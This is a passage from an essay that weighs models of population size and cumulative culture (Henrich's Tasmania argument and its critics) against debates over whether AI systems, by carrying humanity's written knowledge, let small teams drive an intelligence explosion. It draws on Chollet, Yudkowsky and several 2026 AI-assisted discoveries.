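Skill falls if α is larger than the other term and rises if it is smaller. A larger β helps because when learners get widely different results, some will improve on what they copied. Computers can copy perfectly, but people can't. Perfect copying would make both α and β zero, so the skill would neither decay nor improve.

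Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can keep a skill, **N\* = exp(α/β − ε)**. N\* is about 620 learners when α is seven times β, and about 1,670 when α is eight times β. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies N\* by about 2.7, so slightly harder skills need much larger populations.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania. People had walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

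He starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at that time. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 if he also leaves out older people who were unlikely to learn anything new. With 1,000 learners, a skill at a ratio of 7 still improves by 0.48β each generation, while one at a ratio of 8 loses 0.52β. If the Tasmanians had belonged to a pool of 4,000 learners before the sea rose, both skills would have been improving.

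So isolated people should lose hard skills but keep easy ones, and Henrich thinks the archaeology of Tasmania shows this. Stone tools became somewhat finer after rising seas cut the island off, while bone tools grew rarer and then disappeared. One site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen 3,000 years later. Henrich assumes that Tasmanians had the same minds as everyone else and differed only in how many people they could learn from.

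In the model, a lone genius makes little lasting difference. Gifted Tasmanians could have reinvented a lost tool many times, but with too few people to copy it well, it would have vanished each time without leaving a trace in the ground.

Nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian skill, and ratios of 7 and 8 are convenient choices. The Gumbel distribution's long upper tail also matters. In a population of 1,000, it puts the best person about 5.4 standard deviations above average, compared with about 3.2 on an ordinary bell curve. Henrich got the same pattern with another distribution, but that one also has a long tail. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) makes the related criticism that the model works as claimed only with implausibly high levels of skill.

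### What happened in Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) published the attack that drew the most attention, *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and don't seek out the best practitioner. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if everyone learns only from a parent or only copies whatever is most common.

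Henrich had covered part of this in 2004. If people copy the best practitioner a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p. This slows change but leaves the threshold where it was, unless p is zero. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply to the critics by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, cites field evidence that people learn first from their parents and later from anyone who is visibly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich's side has the better argument on this point.

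The critics have a stronger argument about Tasmania itself. Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have given up. People made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after Tasmanians stopped making bone points, they still made woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If isolation had destroyed the most difficult skills first, Tasmanians should have stopped making baskets before bone points.

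Even the claim that Tasmanians once fished is in doubt. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, and Henrich took this as a striking loss, but he also mentions a suggestion that the bones came from the stomachs of seals. He answers that it would be just as puzzling if people on an island surrounded by fish had never learned to catch them.

His stronger reply is a comparison with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. They lived ten degrees further from the equator than the Tasmanians, in a similar climate and on similar food, yet they had bows, nets, barbed spears and good canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous and had stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison counts against the idea that Tasmania's climate made complex tools useless, but it can't show that the Tasmanians once had such tools and lost them.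 In their reply to the critics, Henrich and colleagues deferred Tasmania to a separate paper and wrote that little depends on it. That may be true of the theory, but Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania.

### Counting tools

Comparing many societies avoids relying on evidence from one island. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing gear across ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tools and the working parts in each tool. For example, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16.

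Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. The relationship is loose, since the Trobriand Islands had about five times as many people as Tikopia but fewer kinds of tools. Ten cases is also a very small sample. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither these data nor those from Tasmania support Henrich's model.

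Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, found that population size mattered. In four of the others, toolkits varied only with measures of environmental risk, and people made more elaborate tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation.

Henrich's side answers that most of these studies counted the wrong population. N is the number of people who learn from one another, which can be far larger than a band or a language group if neighbors visit and trade. On a continent, a census of one group is therefore a poor measure of N. Islands are better test cases because contact is easier to judge there, and Kline and Boyd took account of it. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since anyone can blame a negative result on unmeasured contact.

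It also changes what the theory implies about small groups. The Fuegians were few and partly isolated, but they could draw on the inventions of a continent. By the same logic, a group of ten people who can learn from millions has an effective population size (N) larger than ten.

Specialization may also explain part of the pattern. A large society can support full-time smiths and carpenters, who practice more and so can do more difficult work. Vaesen and colleagues point out that this would link larger populations to more complex tools even though fewer people would practice each craft. If so, a larger population helps more by allowing a division of labor than by improving the odds of finding an exceptional person.

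### Groups in the laboratory

*Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes an experiment that varied group size directly. Maxime Derex's team at the University of Montpellier invited 366 male students to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net in a video game, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a short demonstration and then played 15 rounds, in which he could learn from the rest of his group. Larger groups were better at keeping the skills and more often improved on them, although the gains leveled off between groups of 8 and 16.

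This result is also disputed. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Derex's team replied by counting how many players worked on the harder task. The share rose with group size, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2014) varied the number of teachers instead. In one experiment, beginners learned to use image-editing software, and each laboratory generation passed what it knew to the next. Learners who could study five people from the previous generation kept improving over ten generations, while those who could study only one didn't improve. Another experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots, and learners with a single teacher lost the skill faster. Henrich told *Nature* (as excerpted by History News Network)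 that for making fancy tools "it's better to be social than smart". Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* also reports an advantage for larger groups, in an experiment where 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles.

These experiments support the mechanism in Henrich's model more than they support his numbers. Going from one teacher to five made a large difference, but going from 8 players to 16 made little, so a handful of people who share well may get most of the benefit on an easy task. A fishing net in a video game is much simpler than a kayak, and the model predicts that harder skills need more people. Participants in every group also arrived with language, schooling and years of using computers.

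Later work has looked more at how people are connected. Derex and Boyd (2015) had people, and simple computer programs for comparison, build virtual tools. Human reasoning was critical to innovation, but groups made more complex tools than any isolated person did in the same time. Large, partly connected groups did best, probably because people who can all see each other's work soon settle on the same good solution, while separate clusters find different ones that somebody can later combine.

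In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) describe hunter-gatherers living in small camps of mostly unrelated people who move often and belong to a much wider network. They argue that teaching, accurate copying and the recombination of ideas evolved in this setting, and that cultural life partly shaped the human brain. If so, it is hard to separate what brains and culture each contribute to human ability.

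Researchers often call such a population a collective brain, meaning a single system of invention whose output depends on its size and on how well its members learn from one another. Derex and Boyd's results fit that description, but they also leave plenty of room for individual reasoning, since people who never reasoned would have little worth passing on.

### Population and progress over a million years

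In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer extends the argument about population size from single skills to all of human history. He assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can then use the invention, so the percentage growth of technology is proportional to population. He also assumes that for most of history, better technology fed more people rather than making them richer, so population grew in step with technology.

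Together these assumptions imply that a population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. This is faster than exponential growth, where the percentage stays the same. Kremer found that estimates going back a million years fit the pattern fairly well until the 1960s, when growth peaked at about 2% a year. Growth has slowed since, as people in richer countries have had fewer children.

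Kremer also used the melting of the ice as a natural experiment, because it split humanity into populations of very different sizes that had almost no contact for some ten thousand years. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then mainland Australia. Tasmania was further behind, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out. This is the order Kremer's theory predicts, but there are only five cases, and the Old World also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. Richerson, Boyd and the archaeologist Robert Bettinger think that a feedback between population and technology roughly fits the period since the last ice age, but they call the period just before it a great puzzle.

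A larger population speeds up progress much more in Kremer's model than in Henrich's. Doubling the population doubles the rate of progress in Kremer's model, while in Henrich's it adds the same fixed amount to a skill each generation, whether there are a thousand learners or a million. Henrich measures how well people can perform one skill, whereas Kremer counts discoveries of every kind and assumes that each inventor finds something new. If many people make the same discovery, Kremer's theory overstates how much the extra people add to progress.

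## Whether an AI system carries the accumulated knowledge with it

People who agree that human ability depends heavily on inherited knowledge draw opposite conclusions about AI. Some expect an AI system to be one contributor among many, as a person is, so that no single system or project could get far ahead of the rest. Others answer that developers train language models on much of what humanity has written, so whoever owns such a model already has much of that knowledge. If they are right, the need for inherited knowledge does little to hold back a small project, even though human progress depended on it.

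### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, argued the first position in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He was attacking the idea that a "seed AI", a machine slightly better than people at solving problems in general, could set off an explosion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mind is intelligent only in relation to a particular body, upbringing and set of problems. Nobody can make it arbitrarily smarter by improving the brain alone.
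2. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions.
3. No individual can build an intelligence greater than their own. Civilization as a whole may do it, but a single superhuman AI will be no more able than a single person to build its successor.
4. Civilization already improves itself, because science produces tools that help science. Its progress is nevertheless roughly linear, since every gain runs into new bottlenecks.
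5. Better artificial minds will therefore join this process without making it explode.

The third premise is the opposite of Good's unstated premise that one sufficiently clever mind can design an ultraintelligent machine. The fourth would rule out an intelligence explosion even if the whole world took part.

Yudkowsky replied almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that Chollet's premises don't rule out an explosion, but doesn't try to prove that one will happen.

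Chollet supports the first premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but points out that the real world has patterns, and he uses a coin to show what generality means in such a world. A predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Another predictor uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at one half and reaches about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. After a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the first predictor on the 73% coin, and it can also learn a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person soon predicts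 every flip, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads.

Chollet also asks how a human brain would cope in the body of an octopus. It would probably cope badly, but Yudkowsky expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learned to fly airplanes and walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger. A general learner needs some experience before it is good at a specific job, but the theorem gives no reason to think it needs thirty years rather than three days.

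### Ability outside the brain

To support the second premise, Chollet cites children who grew up without human contact and never fully acquired language. He also imagines a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to write. He adds that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world or solve its outstanding problems.

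Yudkowsky answers that human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to build a brain that could develop without them. The visual cortex also needs light in childhood, but nobody concludes that the light contains the skill of seeing. Geniuses such as Einstein and von Neumann had brains of the same design and about the same size as everyone else's. The range among humans is too narrow to reveal much about what lies outside it, much as the smartest chimpanzee is a poor guide to whether any animal can reach the Moon.

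Yudkowsky's best example is the board game Go. No human could reinvent centuries of Go strategy alone and then beat the masters. The first version of the program AlphaGo learned from records of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started without those records and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better than any human. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a later system couldn't surpass the human understanding of science in the same way.

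Human knowledge may be harder to do without in science than in Go, because a program can play millions of games and get an exact result for each, whereas a scientist may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good. Developers of general AI systems have so far followed the first AlphaGo, which learned from human games before practicing against itself, more closely than AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play. They start with the human record and add practice afterwards. Chollet was right that this record matters a great deal, but he concluded that the knowledge would stay outside any one system. Developers have since built much of it into individual systems.

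Yudkowsky attacks the third premise by generalizing it. If no single agent could do much better than civilization had already done with great effort, he argues, no chess computer could have beaten the world champion, as Deep Blue did in 1997. Chollet therefore needs to explain why designing AI differs from chess. Deep Blue is a slightly awkward example, because IBM's engineers and the chess masters who advised them supplied much of its knowledge, so its win shows that one machine can surpass civilization at chess with that kind of help.

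The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case to Chollet's in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, published in the *New Yorker*. He asks what recursive self-improvement would look like in people. Someone with an IQ of 300 would work out how to raise a person's IQ from 300 to 350, that person would work out how to reach 400, and so on. He sees no reason to believe that intelligence works like this. Plenty of people have IQs of 130 or 160, but none of them has found a way to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. He thinks civilization improves itself, rather than individuals, as people invent tools for thinking that everyone can then use, such as a better system of numerals.

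The comparison with IQ is weaker than it looks, because engineers can copy an AI system, change it, test it and discard the failures, which nobody can do with a brain. They have made AI systems much more capable within a few years without fully understanding how any of them works. Chiang has a stronger argument when he says that great projects recruit from a huge population because exceptional people are rare. Whether copies of one system can provide that variety is a separate question.

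### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet explained the fourth premise more fully in a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*. He says people who think science is accelerating are counting papers and patents, which measure the resources put into science. To measure its output, he relies on work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance of major discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years. The ratings stayed flat in every field, although the number of scientists grew exponentially.

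Chollet argues that "exponential friction" limits self-reinforcing progress. He imagines a device that measures its own acceleration and fires its engine harder in proportion. Air resistance would keep it from reaching infinite speed, and without air, another limit would. He sees similar friction in science, where researchers make the easy discoveries first, newcomers have more to learn, experiments get more expensive, and researchers spend more time keeping up with each other's work.

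Yudkowsky rejects the general claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially, because the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time. He broadly agrees about the recent record of science, and again blames human institutions for it. He also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to wait for their experiments. He suggests they might make progress only 50 times as fast, which would still be an enormous change.

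The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history. But he thinks science has accelerated because it builds on its own results, and that a simulated population of average humans would speed it up further if it were larger and ran faster.

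Even if Chollet is right about the flat ratings, they don't support his conclusion. Suppose each equal step in a field takes twice as much effort as the last. If the number of researchers doubles every 20 years, the field advances about one step every 20 years, and its progress looks linear. If the number of AI workers doubles every year, the field advances one step a year. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of 25-fold annual growth, the AI population would double, and the field would advance one step, in less than three months. Progress would still be linear, but fast enough to pass Chan and colleagues' threshold for an intelligence explosion.

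The calculation assumes that only researchers are in short supply. Friction of the kind Chollet describes could still limit the pace if compute or experiments ran short. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert recently made a version of this argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects AI models to become central to AI development and to cause great upheaval within a few years, but thinks friction will keep the trend closer to linear than exponential.

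Chollet presented his view in the interview as an intuition, not a proof, and his emphasis has since changed. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI*, he thinks that simply making models larger has reached its limits and that the field is moving toward systems that adapt to new problems. Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* covers the launch of ARC-AGI-3, his test of how well AI agents handle unfamiliar situations.

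More surprisingly, he now seems to want a form of recursive self-improvement. According to a Summify summary of another interview, he predicts that artificial general intelligence could arrive as early as 2030. He suggests that it might consist of fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large knowledge base, and his laboratory is trying to build something of the kind. A handful of people could write that much code but not the knowledge base, so this picture keeps his second premise while giving a small team a much bigger part than his 2017 essay did.

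### The claim that every leap was social

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas accept that an intelligence explosion is possible and think that in a sense it has already begun, but they deny that it will take the form of a single self-improving mind. Each earlier explosion, they argue, created a new social unit of thinking and left the individual brain much as it was. Among primates, intelligence grew with group size, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then made cumulative culture possible, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of the accumulated knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, but the system still worked.

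They see language models as the next step in this series, because the models are trained on what people have communicated to one another. The next explosion would come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, and intelligence would grow "like a city". They warn that policies meant to prevent a single dominant machine may be aimed at something that will never exist.

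The history is suggestive, but it includes only a few cases, and all of them involve animals that couldn't enlarge or copy their own brains. Cooperation may have been their only way to advance. A system can also be social without being distributed. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results, and one company could run all of those agents in its own data centers.

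### The "society of thought" experiment

Evans and colleagues also claim that debate takes place inside a single AI system. They rely on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped to write. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Kim and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. They used another AI model to count signs of conversation in the chains.

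With the problem and the length of the chain of reasoning held constant, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to pose a question and then answer it, 21 points more likely to shift perspective, and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. For QwQ-32B, the gaps were 46, 38 and 34 points, respectively. Ordinary models of all sizes showed little of this behavior.

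To find out whether the conversation helped, Kim and colleagues tested a smaller model on the Countdown puzzle, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. Artificially strengthening it raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. They had picked this pattern out of thousands, and others linked to conversation helped much less. One chosen at random raised accuracy by about 4 points more than a random pattern with no such link.

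They also trained small models from an earlier stage. One model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps, and it began to question and contradict itself more often, although the reward did not encourage this. Models that first practiced on sample dialogues learned faster than those that practiced on monologues about the same problems. In one model family, the dialogue-trained model scored 38% after 40 steps and the monologue-trained model 28%. In another, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. In the first family, dialogue mostly made learning faster, as a model without any such practice eventually caught up.

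How much of this is social depends on the definitions. Kim and colleagues count phrases like "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, so a person checking a restaurant bill alone would also show one. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results far more often, which may explain a good part of the gain. Evans and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that conversational structure causally accounts for the advantage of leading reasoning models on hard tasks. The causal tests used small models and fairly simple tasks, and the evidence on the large models is statistical.

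Even on a generous reading, the experiment supports the small-team case more than it weakens it, because all the voices come from one model. If good reasoning needs a debate, one system can apparently produce that debate by itself, so Good's single machine seems more plausible. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether voices with the same training can disagree as usefully as people with different lives.

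### Why AI may not need to learn as humans did

The case against Chollet and Evans starts with why humans had to learn from each other. A brain uses a lot of energy and becomes much harder to enlarge as it grows. People learn slowly, sleep for a third of their lives, become less adaptable with age and die without passing on most of what they know. Nobody lives long enough to rediscover, or even read, everything others have found, so people specialize and teach.

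Few of these limits apply to AI in the same way. The cost of building a larger model rises much more gently, and the model doesn't age. It can combine a chemist's reading with a programmer's and a lawyer's, which no human education can do. The biggest difference may be how easily a model can be copied. As Yudkowsky says, every newborn human has to start from nothing, but a company that has spent months training a model can make another copy in minutes, with everything the first one learned. In Henrich's model, isolated groups lose difficult skills because learners copy imperfectly, whereas a computer file can be copied exactly.

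So a project could use the knowledge a large population has produced without having that many people itself. Anyone who argues this way accepts that a small team would need a lot of inherited knowledge, but holds that this knowledge has become portable. That makes it easier to believe that a few people could complete the last stage.

A project can also run many AI agents as its own researchers. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 agents that settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents, which all ran on one unreleased OpenAI model, found that the equations can sometimes "blow up". Outside work was still relevant, since two human scientists were working on the same problem at the time, as Smithsonian Magazine's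 *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports, and a dispute over credit followed. But OpenAI didn't have to recruit 10,000 mathematicians, though how well so many agents coordinate is a separate question.

Copying has a weakness too, because it preserves knowledge without adding any. Human apprentices remember what they learn on the job, while a model mostly keeps what it learns only if someone saves notes for it or trains it again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

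### What the written record leaves out

A model trained on text could know about a skill without being able to perform it, if people pass that skill on by showing it instead of writing it down. Franklin's men had a similar problem in the Arctic, where they had an extensive library but couldn't learn from it how to live there. The Polar Inuit, too, remembered kayaks for decades after they had lost the ability to build them.

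The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this sort of knowledge to keep humans involved in research. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's figures for automation, he argues that people can hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them with the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalize. He therefore predicts that humans will remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every task anyone knows how to describe.

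Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a related objection, that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing each job, which would take years or decades to collect. The author searched hard for a data shortage that would stop an explosion from accelerating and did not find a convincing one, though he expects shortages to slow it down.

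AI research is probably one of the easier jobs to record, because researchers do most of it on computers, and their code, experiment logs and messages stay on the company's machines. An AI company could train its models on all of this, including unpublished failed experiments, but outsiders can't. Five people inside a frontier developer would therefore have much more accumulated knowledge to draw on than five equally talented people outside it, even if both groups had the same published papers and the same number of chips.

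The written record doesn't include the results of experiments that nobody has run. This matters least in mathematics, because a computer can check a finished proof. Experiments in AI research require compute, and those in biology require cells, chemicals and time. If a discoverer mainly needs the written record, AI should do best in mathematics and have more trouble in fields that depend on new experiments or observations.

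### Three discoveries from autumn 2026

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a new type of physical theory in 1954, as the physics blog 4gravitons (2026) recounts in *Yang-Mills Exists*. Physicists later used such theories to describe the strong nuclear force, but they couldn't prove that the quantum version was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it is. The proof settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, which concerns the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

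Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, took on checking OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, so they didn't have to look for errors in the logic. On November 3, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether its definitions matched the ones physicists and mathematicians normally use. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), their statement of November 25, explains that this mattered because the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

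The committee also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. The system therefore built on existing knowledge, and Chollet's second premise holds up well here. But *AI Comes for Quantum Field Theory, Partially Solving Yang-Mills Millennium Problem* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the field this knowledge came from had gone dormant. Unlike the Polar Inuit's kayak builders, mathematical physicists had left their methods on paper, so an AI system could pick them up without a thriving community around it. People were still needed to judge whether OpenAI had interpreted the result correctly, but five outsiders were enough to do that.

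The second discovery concerns two basic problems in computer science. In 3SUM, a program has to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it has to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The known methods took roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers and n³ for a network of n points. Researchers had found small savings but had never lowered the exponents, and many assumed that nobody could. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams showed in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* that the exponents could fall to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent alone would save about 1% of the steps, so the result matters far more for theory than for practice.

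An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it, as Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up. The model inherited the work of the people who had posed both problems, studied them for decades and built a body of theory on the assumption that the exponents couldn't fall. Still, only two people improved the result afterwards, which is about as close as the three cases come to a small team, although a very large company had trained the model.

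In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. That is about 20,000 hours of agent time, or ten years of work for one person if an agent does as much in an hour as a human does. But the agents depended on databases that biologists had filled over decades.

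Claude's CRISPR-like discovery may have depended partly on other researchers' unpublished work. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reported Anthropic's response that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

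If Anthropic is right, two groups reached the same finding separately, and one of them needed only public data and a large search. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents needed human biologists who knew where to look, and that kind of knowledge rarely gets into a database. In either case, the search produced only a candidate. Nobody knew in early October what the enzyme system does, and finding out will probably take laboratory experiments.

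## Lone researchers, teams and the sources of past AI progress

If Anthropic's agents and the Copenhagen biologists did find the same enzyme system separately, such coincidences have happened many times before. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions that more than one person had made independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone almost simultaneously. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the right knowledge has accumulated, and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

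### Would someone else have found it?

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, where he suggested that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the ones made only once are those that need explaining. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful about the word "inevitable". A discovery is inevitable only if enough capable people work on the problem. Nobody knows how many are enough, because historians know who succeeded but rarely how many tried and failed.

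Merton also denied that geniuses are dispensable. He argued that others would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many of them, each finding a part. One genius does the work of "a considerable array of other scientists". This fits the small-team case fairly well, since one exceptional mind could replace many ordinary ones. But because others would eventually make the same discoveries, a small team can't count on keeping one to itself.

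Lists of simultaneous discoveries don't show how common independent discovery is, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count both kinds. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk per project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit protein models in a shared database before they publish, and more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins there.

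Suppose the chance that someone else makes a particular discovery is p each year and stays constant. The chance that nobody else makes it within t years is (1 − p)^t. If p is 3%, there is a 54% chance that nobody else has made the discovery after twenty years. But researchers crowd around problems that look important, which raises p, and at 10% that chance falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that big, visible ideas have plenty of potential discoverers, and that the ideas most easily missed are those that turn out to matter although few people expected them to.

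Byrnes's hypothetical brain-like learning method would be a discovery of this second kind. If only a handful of people take it seriously and the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year, its inventors have an even chance of being the only ones with it for more than six years, provided nobody leaks it. Thousands of people are looking for improvements to language models, so rediscovery is more likely there. At 50% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the inventors would have an even chance of staying ahead for more than one year.

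Isolation can also hurt large communities. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialties. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on problems like it.

### The burden of knowledge

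The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment explains part of this increase, but teams also wrote a growing share of papers in mathematics, which requires little equipment. Their share there rose from 19% to 57%. In the 1950s, a solo author was more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers in science. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo author's to collect at least 1,000 citations. Citations may somewhat overstate the quality of a team's work, because a team has more people to publicize it.

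Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, explains the growth of teams by what inventors have to learn:

1. People are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate. Anyone who wants to add to a field must first learn what is already in it.
2. Each discovery gives the next generation more to learn.
3. New inventors can study for longer, which leaves them less time to invent, or they can master a narrower area.
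4. Narrow specialists can't finish a broad project alone, so they form teams.
5. Each person contributes less, and it takes more people to keep up the same pace.

In his model, the cost of an education is (bD)^ε, where b is its breadth, D is the depth of knowledge in the field and ε is a positive number. If D doubles and people study only as much as before, b has to halve. A project that needed four specialists would then need eight.

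Jones illustrates this with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to one historian, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, and he joined them.

Jones tested the theory on 2.1 million US patents granted from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about eight months per decade, and solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. Patents that built on more earlier patents also had larger teams. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents on amusement devices averaged 1.41.

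In 31 of 36 fields, the average age at a first patent was about 29. This seemed to contradict the theory, since inventors in deep fields should need more schooling and so start later. Jones answers that people choose their fields, so if one demanded many more years of study for the same reward, fewer would enter it until the rewards evened out. People would therefore study for about as long in every field, and those in deep fields would learn a smaller part of their field. The explanation is plausible, though he built it to fit a fact he already knew. The ages are also less reliable than the rest of his data, because he got them by matching names and zip codes on a public birthday website, which worked for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up.

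The first step of the argument doesn't hold for AI models, because a new copy has nothing to relearn. The burden still falls on the people who direct the models and judge their work, but much of the pressure to add specialists goes away.

### When a star dies

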